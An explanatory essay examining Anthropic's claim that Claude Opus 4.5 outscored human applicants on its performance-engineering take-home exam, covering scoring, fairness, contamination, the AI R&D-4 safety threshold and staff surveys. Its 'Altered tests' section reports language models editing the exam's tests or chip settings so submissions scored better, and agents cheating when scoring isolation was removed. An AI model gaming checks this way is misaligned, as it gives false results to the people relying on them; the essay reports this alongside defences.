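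Given enough time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-tier model that Anthropic had released about two months before Claude Opus 4.5, also beat the best two-hour human score. Its margin was slightly larger than the one Claude Opus 4.5 achieved in two hours. The launch claim is therefore notable because Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human score within the time limit.

### Getting below the floor

Claude Opus 4's best score is 116 cycles above the 2,048-cycle floor, while all of Claude Opus 4.5's scores are below the floor. A program can only get below the floor by avoiding some of the fetches, so Claude Opus 4.5 must have found some form of the trick.

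The cycle counts also give a rough idea of how far Claude Opus 4.5 took the trick. A program that reuses only the root of the tree still needs at least 1,792 cycles for its remaining loads. The Claude Code session ended at 1,790, so its program must have saved at least a few fetches below the root. A program that also reuses the whole of the next level needs at least 1,536 cycles for its loads. The longer runs scored 1,487 and 1,363, so they must have extended the trick to at least a third level.

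Claude Opus 4 probably never found the trick. Its 2,164 cycles are close to the 2,107 that *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* reports for a program that fetches every node, and it got no further after many hours in the harness. Gemini 3 Pro stalled at almost the same cycle count. A model would be expected to stall like this if all its attempts shared the same wrong assumption. The score alone doesn't prove that Claude Opus 4 missed the trick, because a program that uses it can still be slow if its schedule is poor. The beginner's program, for example, used the trick but took 2,333 cycles.

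The best human score in two hours was also below the floor, and Hume mentions that this person used Claude 4 heavily and steered it. "Claude 4" could mean Claude Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Either way, the candidate and the model together reached about 1,790 cycles in two hours, while Claude Opus 4 alone reached 2,164 after many hours. The candidate evidently contributed something that the model did not come up with in the harness, even with more time, and an obvious guess is the idea of avoiding fetches.

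Hume does not describe the instructions given to the models in the harness, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether those models also received a hint. If the instructions gave no target, the score of 1,579 shows that Claude Opus 4.5 doubted the floor without prompting in at least one try, which would be more impressive than the result of the session Hume watched. If the instructions included a target below 2,048, the harness runs have the same weakness as that session. People who try the published version get such a hint, because Anthropic lists the models' scores in the README.

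### Where Anthropic's accounts differ

Anthropic described these results in the launch post's main text and footnote, and two months later in Hume's post and the README, but the wording does not always match.

In the main text of the launch post, Anthropic wrote that within the two-hour limit the model "scored higher than any human candidate ever". Hume wrote that the best human submission is well ahead of anything Claude has produced, including its long runs in the harness. These statements are compatible if the time limit in the launch post applies to the humans as well as the model, in which case Claude beat every human's two-hour score but was beaten by at least one person who took longer. In the README, Anthropic also puts the best human performance substantially ahead of all six model scores, including 1,363, but declines to say by how much.

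The footnote is harder to reconcile with the later accounts. In it, Anthropic wrote that "without a time limit", the model in Claude Code "matched the best-ever human candidate". Read literally, this means that Claude equalled the fastest solution by any human, however long that person worked on it, which contradicts both Hume's post and the README. In Hume's account, Claude took two hours to match the best human result achieved within two hours.

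The most likely explanation is that the footnote refers to the session Hume watched. Perhaps nobody had set a time limit for that session, and "best-ever" meant the best score within the exam's normal two hours. If so, all the accounts agree on the facts, and the footnote is badly worded because it makes the model sound slower than it was and the human it tied with sound better than they were.

Alternatively, Anthropic may have run a longer Claude Code session and never published the score, or somebody may have submitted the record human solution after the launch. Some candidates wrote miniature compilers for version 1, so very good human solutions existed long before the launch. But version 1 allowed several processor cores and had fewer instructions, and it isn't clear how Anthropic would have compared those scores with version 2's. Outsiders can't settle the question without a date and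 a cycle count for the fastest human solution.

The launch post also doesn't mention that the exam's designer had told the model what score was possible. If the tie in the footnote is the one Hume describes, the model reached it with that hint. This would change how to interpret the tie, but it wouldn't affect the headline claim unless the harness runs had similar help.

The model's settings are also uncertain. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an outside summary of the release, attributes the exam result to parallel test-time compute with high effort and a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The effort and budget match the general methodology note in the launch post, which Anthropic applied to "all evals" with two named exceptions. But Anthropic also says in the note that it averaged results over five independent trials, whereas parallel test-time compute selects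 from several tries. Anthropic probably wrote the note with the standard benchmarks in mind, so the budget for the exam may have been different.

Anthropic had drawn criticism for this style of reporting before. Claude 4's launch benchmarks included a second set of scores for which an internal model had chosen the best of several attempts. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* called the presentation arguably misleading, because users had no access to the version that earned those scores. Anthropic disclosed its method for the exam on launch day, and VentureBeat reported both the parallel attempts and the tie without a time limit. But readers who saw only the main text would naturally assume that one model took the exam once. The closest case Anthropic has published is the Claude Code session, in which Claude had a hint and tied the best human.

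## Was the comparison with human candidates fair?

TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) warned the day after the launch that judging language models on tests designed for humans can mislead, but did not explain why. The possible reasons vary in importance, and whether the comparison was fair also depends on what it is used to claim. Anthropic's literal claim was that Claude produced a faster program in two hours than any applicant had. Many readers will have drawn the broader conclusion that Claude is now a better engineer than the best people.

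### Who the humans were

Claude beat job applicants, but the best applicant's score is a poor guide to how well people can do. Although the applicants had a good reason to try hard, with salaries starting at $350,000, some were new graduates, and nothing suggests that the world's best performance engineers were among them. The comparison also left out Anthropic's own staff. Hume reports that one very capable colleague scored higher than any candidate so far on the exam that later replaced this one.

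The pool was also smaller than 1,000 people. Anthropic has not published how many took version 2, the only version with the two-hour limit. About 1,000 people completed the exam over a year and a half, or 55 a month. Version 2 was in use for at most six months before Claude Opus 4.5 beat it, so at that rate no more than about 330 people took it. If 250 people took it, and they were as good as the earlier applicants, there is only a one in four chance that the strongest of all 1,000 applicants was among them.

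The choice of comparison group has affected an AI model's ranking before. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored near the top on the American bar exam, but according to a later re-analysis, that ranking depended heavily on which test takers it used. Anthropic's claim is less exposed to this problem because it concerns the top score and not a percentile. Adding weak applicants to the pool can't make Claude look better, since it doesn't change the top human score. The claim is weakened only if strong people are missing from the pool, as some surely were.

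Anthropic also let candidates use AI, and the person with the best two-hour score relied heavily on Claude 4. The launch claim therefore compares a new Claude model working alone with a person using an older one. If anything, access to AI made the record harder to beat, because candidates who thought they would do better without it didn't have to use it. But the record also depends on which models were available at the time, since an applicant with a better model would probably have done better.

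METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has measured an effect of this kind. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study is a small first test of a method, but the task resembles the exam, and the difference is large for a change of assistant.

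A comparison fairer to the human candidates would put Claude Opus 4.5 alone against good engineers using Claude Opus 4.5. Hume doubted that a person could add much in two hours, because Claude works so quickly that anyone trying to steer it would keep finding out too late what it had done. Hume designed the exam and watched Claude take it, so this is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic has not published a comparison that would test it.

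Anthropic wrote "human candidate", and the claim holds on that wording. It does not cover the best engineers, or what applicants could have done with the tools available a few weeks later.

### The two-hour limit

According to Hume, candidates typically spend half of the two hours reading the files and understanding the problem before they optimize anything. Claude reads far faster, so it can spend most of the two hours optimizing.

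The cut from four hours to two made this worse. If reading takes an hour either way, candidates went from three hours of optimizing to one. Version 2 did begin with cleaner code, and a documentation page on Mintlify also lists better debugging tools and more detailed instructions, but these changes can hardly have made up for two lost hours.

Hume shortened the exam to make scheduling easier, months before testing Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic did not choose the time limit to favor that model. Speed is also an advantage at work, where a fast kernel today is better than the same kernel next week. But the ranking changes with more time, since the fastest human solution was well ahead of even Claude Opus 4.5's longest runs.

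METR had found a similar pattern in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that it gave to both AI agents and human experts. The agents scored higher than the experts when given two hours, but lower when given 32. A two-hour exam would have shown only the agents' lead.

Models have since become much better at long tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about five hours, meaning it succeeded on about half of the software tasks that take a human engineer that long. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By this measure, a two-hour exam was well within Claude Opus 4.5's reach, so its strong score was not a fluke.

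The five-hour figure is uncertain, however. METR bases it on how long human testers took, and their times vary widely. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the true figure could be anywhere from about two to eleven and a half hours. A time horizon is also based on whether a model can complete tasks, whereas the exam has no set endpoint and rewards whoever gets furthest.

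An hour of human work also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for the models than tasks that take people two minutes, but beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with human time. Giving a person and a model the same two hours therefore doesn't treat them equally in the way that giving two people the same two hours does.

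The objection about the time limit changes the meaning of the literal claim most. Claude was ahead of every candidate at two hours, but a person who kept working could still overtake it.

### One sitting against several

A candidate takes the exam once, but Anthropic ran several attempts by Opus 4.5 in parallel and selected among them to get the score in its launch claim. The Decoder called this "an important caveat".

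Scoring Claude on the best of several attempts gives it no information that a candidate lacks, because the simulator shows which program is fastest and candidates have it too. They can also try a dozen variants and submit the best. A common objection to such scores is that in real use nobody knows which answer is best, but that doesn't apply here.

Ten copies of a model working in parallel for two hours do twenty hours of work in total. A candidate could do that much in two hours only by running several AI sessions at once, which the rules on AI use did not obviously prevent.

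But the human record is also the best of many attempts, because it is the top score among everyone who took version 2. If Claude's attempts were no better than the applicants', so that all the scores were random draws from the same distribution, ten attempts against 250 applicants would give Claude the top score about 4% of the time (10 in 260). With 250 attempts, it would have the top score half the time. A handful of attempts would therefore be very unlikely to put an average performer above every applicant, but hundreds might. Anthropic has not published how many attempts Claude made, and it had earlier used the equivalent of 256 attempts per question on a science benchmark.

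Parallel attempts are a legitimate way to test whether Anthropic could get a faster program from Claude in two hours than from any applicant, though their cost is unknown. They are a poor basis for comparing one engineer with one run of the model. The single Claude Code session, in which Claude received a hint and tied the best human result, is better evidence for that comparison.

### Anthropic as examiner

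Anthropic wrote the exam, ran the model, scored the result and announced it in a product launch. The scoring leaves little room for favouritism, because a program's answers are either right or wrong and the simulator counts the cycles. Anyone can now run the simulator to check how the scoring works, but Hume's post lists the scores without the programs that produced them, so outsiders can't verify the result.

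The choice of what to announce left more room for bias. Anthropic uses the exam as an internal benchmark for new models, and like any company it can publicize its most impressive internal results. Readers don't learn about the private tests on which a new model did badly. A striking result that a company selects for a launch is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than the same result on a test that somebody else chose in advance.

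Hume's later account makes outright exaggeration of the score less likely. It includes the hint, the tie and the lead people still had with unlimited time, none of which helped the marketing. Hume also asks anyone who gets below 1,487 cycles to send in their code. The result was also a nuisance for Anthropic, which lost a hiring test that had worked well. The scores are probably accurate, even though Anthropic publicized them as promotion.

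### Could Claude have seen the exam before?

The exam was not public until January 2026, but more than 1,000 people had the files on their own computers before then, so a solution could have been included in Claude's training data.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) lists the sources of the training data, which include public web pages up to May 2025, conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them, and data that Anthropic generated internally. The exam or its solutions could have entered through any of these. A candidate might have posted a solution to version 1 online. Another might have pasted the exam into Claude for help, with the training setting switched on. Anthropic's engineers had the exam and many solutions to it, and some of that material could have ended up in the internal data. These routes are conjecture, and Anthropic has not said whether it checked for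 them.

Anthropic does describe how it tried to keep published benchmarks out of the training data. It removed documents that contained five or more exact matches with a benchmark's questions and answers. For longer tests, it compared every run of 20 consecutive tokens and dropped documents with more than 40% overlap. It also filtered out documents containing canary strings, which are markers that some authors put in their tests so that developers can find copies. Staff then searched the data by hand for the benchmarks on which Anthropic reports results. The exam is not among the capability benchmarks in the card's table of contents.

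Despite these methods, rephrased questions and official solutions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, stayed in the training data. On one AIME question, Claude's working ended with 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but Claude wrote the correct answer, 237, which did not follow from its working. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorization. A leaked exam solution might be harder to filter out than a mathematics question, because two programs for the same task can share very little text.

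Hume's session is the best evidence against a serious leak. A model that had memorized a fast program would probably have written it early on, much as Claude jumped to 237. Instead, Claude improved its score gradually and needed a hint to get past the memory bottleneck. Claude Opus 4.5 also solved a new optimization problem that Hume had just written as a replacement, so no applicant could have leaked it. Hume attributed this to Claude's wide knowledge of similar problems. Such knowledge is a fair advantage, and many candidates have it too.

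The session does not rule out smaller advantages. If Claude had seen the exam's instructions or simulated chip before, it would have had less to work out at the start, a stage that takes people an hour. Repeated testing could also have helped, even without leaked text, because a team that tries each new model and harness on the same exam may keep changes that happen to suit that exam. Hume calls the later harness improvements generic, and the launch score came before them. Anthropic could test for both effects by changing the hash and the shape of the tree and rerunning the model.

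A memorized solution is unlikely to explain the score. Some prior exposure is possible, and nobody outside Anthropic can estimate how much it would have helped.

### Does the score mean the same thing for a model?

Even if none of this affected the result, it would still be unclear what a record score shows about Claude as an engineer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on work-sample tests, sets out the standard view among measurement researchers that evidence can support a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, but cannot make the test itself valid. Anthropic's limited evidence supports using the exam to choose people, and using it to judge a model requires separate evidence.

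The same paper describes how a test score can mislead when it depends on something other than the ability being tested. If that other factor makes the test easier for people who lack the ability, the problem is called "construct-irrelevant easiness". The paper's main example is copying an AI's answer. Hume's exam had this problem once most human candidates could score higher by handing the whole task to Claude.

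A person who writes a small compiler in two hours has almost certainly understood the chip, because nobody types fast enough to get there by trial and error. Claude can write and test code so quickly that it needs less understanding to do the same. Its score may reflect good judgement about the problem, many quick experiments, or a mixture of the two, and it is impossible to tell which from the cycle count.

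*Position* (2025) argues more generally against giving human tests to AI at all. Researchers calibrate these tests only on people, and the trait behind the scores may not exist in a model in the same form. Without new evidence, nobody knows what a model's score measures. This argument is strongest for tests of hidden traits such as personality. It has less force against the exam, because the cycle count directly measures the program Claude wrote, which runs in 1,579 cycles. The argument does apply when someone concludes from that program that Claude is an excellent performance engineer.

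*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also warns about tests that leave out part of what they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which concerns benchmarks for language models, treats this as a question of content validity, or whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of an ability. The exam covers one kernel on one simulated chip. An employer can accept that gap with people if high scorers are also good at the rest of the job. For work samples in general, psychologists have estimated the correlation between scores and job performance at about .33. That estimate comes from comparing people with one another, and there is no such estimate for models. To get one, Anthropic would have to test many models and see whether those with higher exam scores also did better at months of real performance work.

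A model's abilities seem to be less even than an engineer's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a METR task that calls for judgement, in which models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, whereas models do much better on coding problems that a computer can check. The gap is narrowing, since METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Anthropic's exam is about as easy to check as a task can be, so it tests the kind of work that models do best.

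## What limits did Anthropic acknowledge, and how did outsiders respond?

In the launch post, Anthropic acknowledged that the exam does not test collaboration, communication or "the instincts that develop over years". It still said the result "raises questions about how AI will change engineering as a profession", and it promised more results from its own research on such changes.

The instincts on that list are a technical skill, so Anthropic's concession covered more than social skills. An experienced engineer may suspect, before measuring anything, that a slowdown comes from the network or that a benchmark result is too good to be true. Candidates have little use for such instincts in the exam, which has one self-contained program and a simulator that always counts correctly.

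On the same day it published the model's system card, which contains a much more detailed account of what the model could not do.

### The job of a junior researcher

Anthropic's safety policy at the time set capability thresholds and required extra safeguards for any model that crossed one. One threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic tracked this ability because a model that could do much of the company's research might speed up AI progress until existing ways of assessing and reducing risk stopped working. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult".

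Anthropic uses "rule-out" tests made up of short tasks that a junior researcher might do on an ordinary day. A model that fails most of them cannot do the job, but passing them doesn't show that it can, because the job also includes long projects that the tests do not cover. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on one set of scaled-down research projects, where Anthropic had decided that any score below 0.6 would rule out AI R&D-4. It also passed Anthropic's thresholds for most tasks in another set, which included optimizing a kernel.

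Anthropic thought it noteworthy that the model had "just barely reached" these levels. That is a fair description of the 0.604 result, but not of every result in the other set. On a task to speed up the training of a small language model, Claude's solution achieved a 16.5-fold speedup, compared with fourfold for an expert's. Claude fell short elsewhere, for example on the harder version of a forecasting problem, where it made larger errors than the human baseline.

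For these safety tests, Anthropic counted the best score from any version of the model it tried during training. This was cautious because a higher score makes a dangerous ability harder to rule out. Picking the best of several attempts on the hiring exam was less cautious, since it made the model look more impressive.

Because the tests could no longer rule out much, Anthropic also surveyed 18 technical staff, recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own AI research and engineering tasks, took notes, and estimated how much it raised their productivity. When asked, none of the 18 thought the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats.

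Anthropic had decided in advance that the survey would support ruling out the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could automate the junior job and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. The median estimate was a 100% gain, or twice normal output. The mean was a 220% gain, or 3.2 times normal output, which would have exceeded the limit if Anthropic had used the mean. A few people evidently gave very high estimates. If all 18 gave a figure, the nine who reported gains of at least 100% must have averaged more than 340%.

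Two months earlier, Anthropic had asked seven researchers about Claude Sonnet 4.5. None thought it could replace a junior researcher either, and five of the six who gave a number put their productivity gain between 15% and 40%. The groups were small and Anthropic chose them differently, so the jump to 100% is only suggestive. Most of the 18 also said they would rather lose Claude Opus 4.5 than Claude Code. Much of the gain therefore came from the tool and would have remained with an older model.

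Anthropic expected Claude Opus 4.5 to fail in a junior researcher's job, given the same information and access. The model would probably not stay coherent and make progress on its own over several weeks. It would not investigate problems, communicate and collaborate as a junior colleague could, and it would lack the broad judgement that long projects need. Survey participants similarly said that the model excelled at well-specified tasks but lacked an employee's grasp of the overall goal. Even so, Anthropic considered it plausible that models with very good supporting software were not far from the threshold.

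### Why both documents can be right

A model could outscore every applicant for a highly paid engineering job on this exam and still be unable to replace a junior researcher. The exam requires one excellent result on a task that somebody else has defined, with an exact score after every change, while the AI R&D-4 threshold covers everything a junior researcher does in the job. A model that did nine-tenths of that work superbly would still be below the threshold, because Anthropic would need a person for the rest.

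Long projects are also harder than short ones because mistakes accumulate. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting through a working day without an error that ruins the project. Its chance of getting through ten such days is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A model that notices and repairs its own errors would do better, but noticing them takes the kind of judgement that Anthropic expected Claude Opus 4.5 to lack.

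Anthropic predicted in the system card that models would soon be able to solve every well-defined, short task that human experts can do, but would still fail at much longer tasks and at working with people over long periods. The exam is a well-defined, short task, so the record score fits this prediction and does not contradict the finding on AI R&D-4.

A sceptic might reply that Anthropic had reasons to make the model sound strong in a product launch and weak in a safety assessment, but the incentive to understate its abilities was probably modest. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to argue that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk of pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic believed it could make that argument if it had to, and Claude Opus 4.5 already ran under the security standard that AI R&D-4 requires. The company also promised to write a report making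 this argument for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid close calls about the threshold. It wrote one for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed it in March.

In January 2026, Hume described more concretely the work that remained for people. He said performance engineers at Anthropic still had plenty to do, but their work had shifted towards difficult debugging, system design, performance analysis, working out how to verify that systems are correct, and making Claude's code simpler and more elegant.

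Hume added that such skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. A two-hour exam therefore cannot measure most of the work that was left to people, and Claude's score is a poor guide to how soon it could take over that work. This caveat is stronger than the one in the launch post because it concerns the technical core of the performance engineer's job.

### How the press reported the record

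Journalists in November 2025 had only the launch material as a source. VentureBeat called the result "a notable milestone" and described its conditions most fully. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.5 Sets New Bar for Coding AI* (2025) presented the result as support for Anthropic's argument that AI is starting to rival or surpass expert engineers on specific tasks. TechTalks thought it was perhaps more telling for "the future of automated labor" than the model's standard benchmark scores. Business Insider also covered the exam, and Briefly's *Anthropic has a 2-hour engineering take-home test* reproduces parts of the Business Insider article.

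Their readers learned different amounts about how Anthropic had obtained the score:

| Outlet | Best of several attempts? | Tie with the best human? | Skills the exam leaves out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | yes | yes | yes |
| The Decoder | yes | yes, but not that there was no time limit | yes |
| Briefly | yes | no | in general terms |
| *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* | names the method without explaining it | no | no |
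| eWeek | no | no | only "soft skills" |
| TechTalks | no | no | no, but warns about human tests in general |

Neither eWeek nor TechTalks indicated that Claude took the exam more than once. eWeek also reduced Anthropic's caveat to soft skills, leaving out the point about instincts.

Business Insider explained the method most plainly, saying that Anthropic gave the model several chances and picked its best answer. It also cited a 2024 Glassdoor review of an Anthropic test with four levels, in which candidates build a system and add functions to it, but noted that this may not be the same exam. The two are probably different, because the performance engineering exam has a single task, but Anthropic did not describe the exam's contents until two months later.

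After Hume's post in January, the reported claim became more modest. The Decoder wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 had matched the best candidates, not beaten them, and mentioned that people still did better with unlimited time. Coverage in both months mostly followed Anthropic's own wording, so the bolder claim in the earlier post reached more general readers.

### What engineers made of it

The boldest reading came from Adam Wolff, who works at Anthropic. Wolff wrote around the launch that Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code offered a glimpse of a future in which "software engineering is done", perhaps as soon as the first half of 2026. Wolff expected programmers to stop checking AI-written code, for the same reason they do not check compiler output.

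Wolff's evidence was that the model now routinely worked for 20 or 30 minutes without help and had often finished the task by then. That was impressive in 2025, but far short of the weeks of independent work in Anthropic's description of a junior researcher. The comparison with compilers is also doubtful, because a compiler translates a program by fixed rules, whereas a request in English leaves many decisions open, and somebody has to check whether the model made them well. Two months later, Hume listed verifying systems and simplifying Claude's code among the tasks that kept Anthropic's engineers busy. Wolff's forecast is easier to defend if "software engineering" means writing code than if it includes everything on Hume's list.

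Many programmers outside Anthropic were enthusiastic about the model for reasons that had little to do with the exam. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called it the best model available and recommended it especially for coding. Mowshowitz's review of the system card praised Anthropic for publishing about 150 pages when Google had only briefly described its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, but complained that Anthropic too had withheld the results of several tests. Mowshowitz also presumed that Claude's training data still contained benchmark material besides the AIME questions. This is a reason to be cautious about any impressive score, but it isn't specific evidence about the hiring exam.

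Simon Willison's early experience was more mixed. TechTalks reported that he used Claude Opus 4.5 to reorganize existing code across nearly 40 files, then went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and lost hardly any productivity. A record on a hard exam may make little difference to someone whose daily tasks an older model already handles well. Opinion had shifted by February 2026, when Willison (2026) quoted a programmer as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Another programmer he quoted had tried to defeat Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex with projects that would take a person months, and reported that the models kept completing them correctly. These are individual impressions, but they concern larger projects than the exam.

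In *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, Peter Cawley was amused that one part of Anthropic was showing that compiler engineers might become obsolete while another was trying to hire the best ones in the world. Cawley thought the two efforts were compatible, because software engineers should automate their current problems and move on to new ones, and human experts can teach AI models much as lecturers teach undergraduates. Cawley considered the exam an "OK proxy" for a compiler engineer's work, but preferred it without the two-hour limit.

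Readers of the technology news site Slashdot were harsher, and many of the comments under its *Anthropic's AI Keeps Passing Its Own Company's Job Interview* (2026) dismissed Hume's post as marketing. One reader joked that the exam was like a job test in which applicants run ten miles and lose to a rusty 1998 Ford Fiesta. The comparison works well as a criticism of the exam as a way to choose people, but less well as a criticism of Claude, because a car is still useful to anyone who needs a parcel taken ten miles.

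Another reader asked whether Anthropic had tried giving Claude the assignments it gives its engineers. It had done so on a small scale, when survey participants tried the model on their own work. Someone else argued that even a coder who never wrote a bug would be only part of the way to replacing a programmer, because the job also requires handling uncertainty and bad specifications and knowing what to ask. Anthropic itself expected similar failures from the model.

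A reader at an engineering school commented that staff there had photographed exam questions and given them to Google's Gemini, which never scored below a B-minus overall, even on graduate-level exams. This is one person's report about a different model, but it fits Anthropic's prediction about short, well-defined tasks.

### Was the staff survey good evidence?

Anthropic's finding on AI R&D-4 depended heavily on the 18 survey participants, because Claude Opus 4.5 had passed most of the tests meant to settle the question. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, agreed that the model was very probably below the threshold, but would have been much less sure based on the system card alone. Greenblatt mainly objected to the standard Anthropic had set. If a quarter of the participants had believed that the model could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic would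 still have counted the survey as ruling this out, although that many expert users saying yes would be a strong warning.

Nobody answered yes, so the lax standard did not affect the result. The short time participants spent with the model is a bigger problem. Anthropic required a little over two hours, about the length of the hiring exam, and asked them to judge the model against a job whose hardest part is staying on course for weeks. Greenblatt recommended giving participants at least a week or two with the model, publishing the exact questions, and building tests from tasks that take a person a week or more.

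Anthropic used a similar survey of 16 staff for Claude Opus 4.6 and made it the main evidence in part of its February 2026 risk report. By then, most of its automated tests had stopped being informative. METR, which had access to the survey questions, examines them in detail in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Respondents who put the chance at 1% or 45% would therefore have given the same answer, even though a 45% chance would not justify calling the risk very low.

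Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But Anthropic told METR that one of them never directly answered the question, so METR considered the published summary inaccurate. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. However, Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so any change of mind could only make the model look safer.

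METR also criticized the survey's wording. Staff could see from the title and opening that Anthropic would use the survey to decide on a safety level, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording and the small sample minor issues. It was more concerned about whether staff can make these judgments at all, because its own experiments with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

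The review covers a later model and a different questionnaire, so its specific findings do not necessarily apply to the 18 people who tried Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not publish the answer options given to the 18 or report any follow-ups. But METR's doubts about judgement apply to both groups, and a larger sample would not remove them. The 18 were already a large share of Anthropic's heaviest users, knew the tools better than almost anyone, and worked for the company that was about to release the model.

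METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the risk report alone. Greenblatt took essentially the same position on Claude Opus 4.5, that the conclusion was right but Anthropic's published evidence did not establish it.

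When METR (2026) published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the risk report to make clear that one participant had not answered directly and that the question had assumed only modest improvements to the model's tools. METR recommended that future surveys include more participants, use neutral wording, and either offer an answer option for chances below 1% or let participants give any percentage.

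METR's broadest objection was to the focus on full automation. If AI ran every experiment, wrote all the code and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, AI progress could speed up dramatically even though the junior researcher's job would not be fully automated.

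## How have people and newer models scored since the exam was published?

In January 2026, after the exam had stopped working as a timed test, Anthropic put it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone could download the simulator, the starter kernel, the trace viewer and a script that checks a program's answers and prints its cycle count. People start with the slowest kernel, as in version 1, but the simulated chip is the one from version 2, so Hume treats the scores as comparable with version 2's.

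The published exam has no time limit. Anthropic invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles, Claude Opus 4.5's best score at launch, to email their code and ideally a résumé to its performance recruiters. By then, Anthropic had reached 1,363 cycles with the same model, and it warned that new models might change what impressed it.

Hume's reason for the release was that people with unlimited time were still ahead of Claude. The best human score was substantially better than Claude's, but Anthropic did not publish it. Anthropic gave no reason for this, but publishing the score would have given people a strong hint, as a number did for Claude in the session Hume watched.

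### Altered tests

On the first day, Anthropic received entries below 1,300 cycles, but none was valid because in each one a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. On 21 January, Anthropic added a warning to the README with an example of how this happens. The simulator's code still supports several cores, but Anthropic deliberately limited the chip to one. A model splits the work across cores, gets no speedup, and traces the problem to the setting that imposes this limit. It then changes the setting as if it were a bug, which lowers the cycle count without improving the kernel.

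A model could do all this without intending to cheat if it mistook a rule of the exam for a bug. A person who doesn't read the changes will not notice the mistake either.

Anthropic asked entrants to tell their AI agents not to change the tests folder, and to run a command before submitting to list any changes to it. On the same day, it replaced a link in the folder with a real copy of the simulator, presumably so that edits to the main copy would not affect the score. These measures still depend on entrants being careful and honest. In *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, Cawley thought the default tests were easy to cheat but that anyone reviewing the code would notice.

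Paradigm's public leaderboard gets too many entries for that, so it runs an entrant's code only long enough to produce the list of instructions for the chip. The judge checks that the list contains only permitted operations, then runs it on a trusted simulator that the entrant's code never touches. It does this for nine new sets of random inputs and records the worst cycle count, so one lucky set can't improve a program's score.

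Researchers who use the exam to study AI agents also need to keep the scoring code separate from the agents. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* describes a system called AEvo, in which one agent periodically revises the instructions and tools of another agent that writes the kernels. Neither agent can see or change the scoring code. When the researchers removed the part of the system that enforces this, the agents cheated in two of three runs, and those runs produced no valid score. The remaining run reached 1,167 cycles without cheating.

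### What people have reached

Paradigm's leaderboard began as a community project and kept its standings when it moved to the firm's site. Paradigm counts 650 players and 11,757 runs, or about 18 per player.

None of these scores are purely human, because entrants may use AI. According to Baidya, a member of Paradigm promoted the leaderboard as "a really great test for AI tool proficiency". Some entrants leave nearly everything to the models. One commenter on the discussion site Hacker News reported beating 1,487 cycles by switching between language models, and admitted they didn't fully understand the solution.

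Others used AI to learn. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, Tejo describes opening the files and having no idea what the words meant. Tejo found Anthropic's list of model scores encouraging, because it meant that language models could solve the problem and could presumably explain it. Tejo learned from a chatbot and reached 1,474 cycles, just under the threshold. The beginner mentioned earlier, who learned in a similar way, stopped at 2,333.

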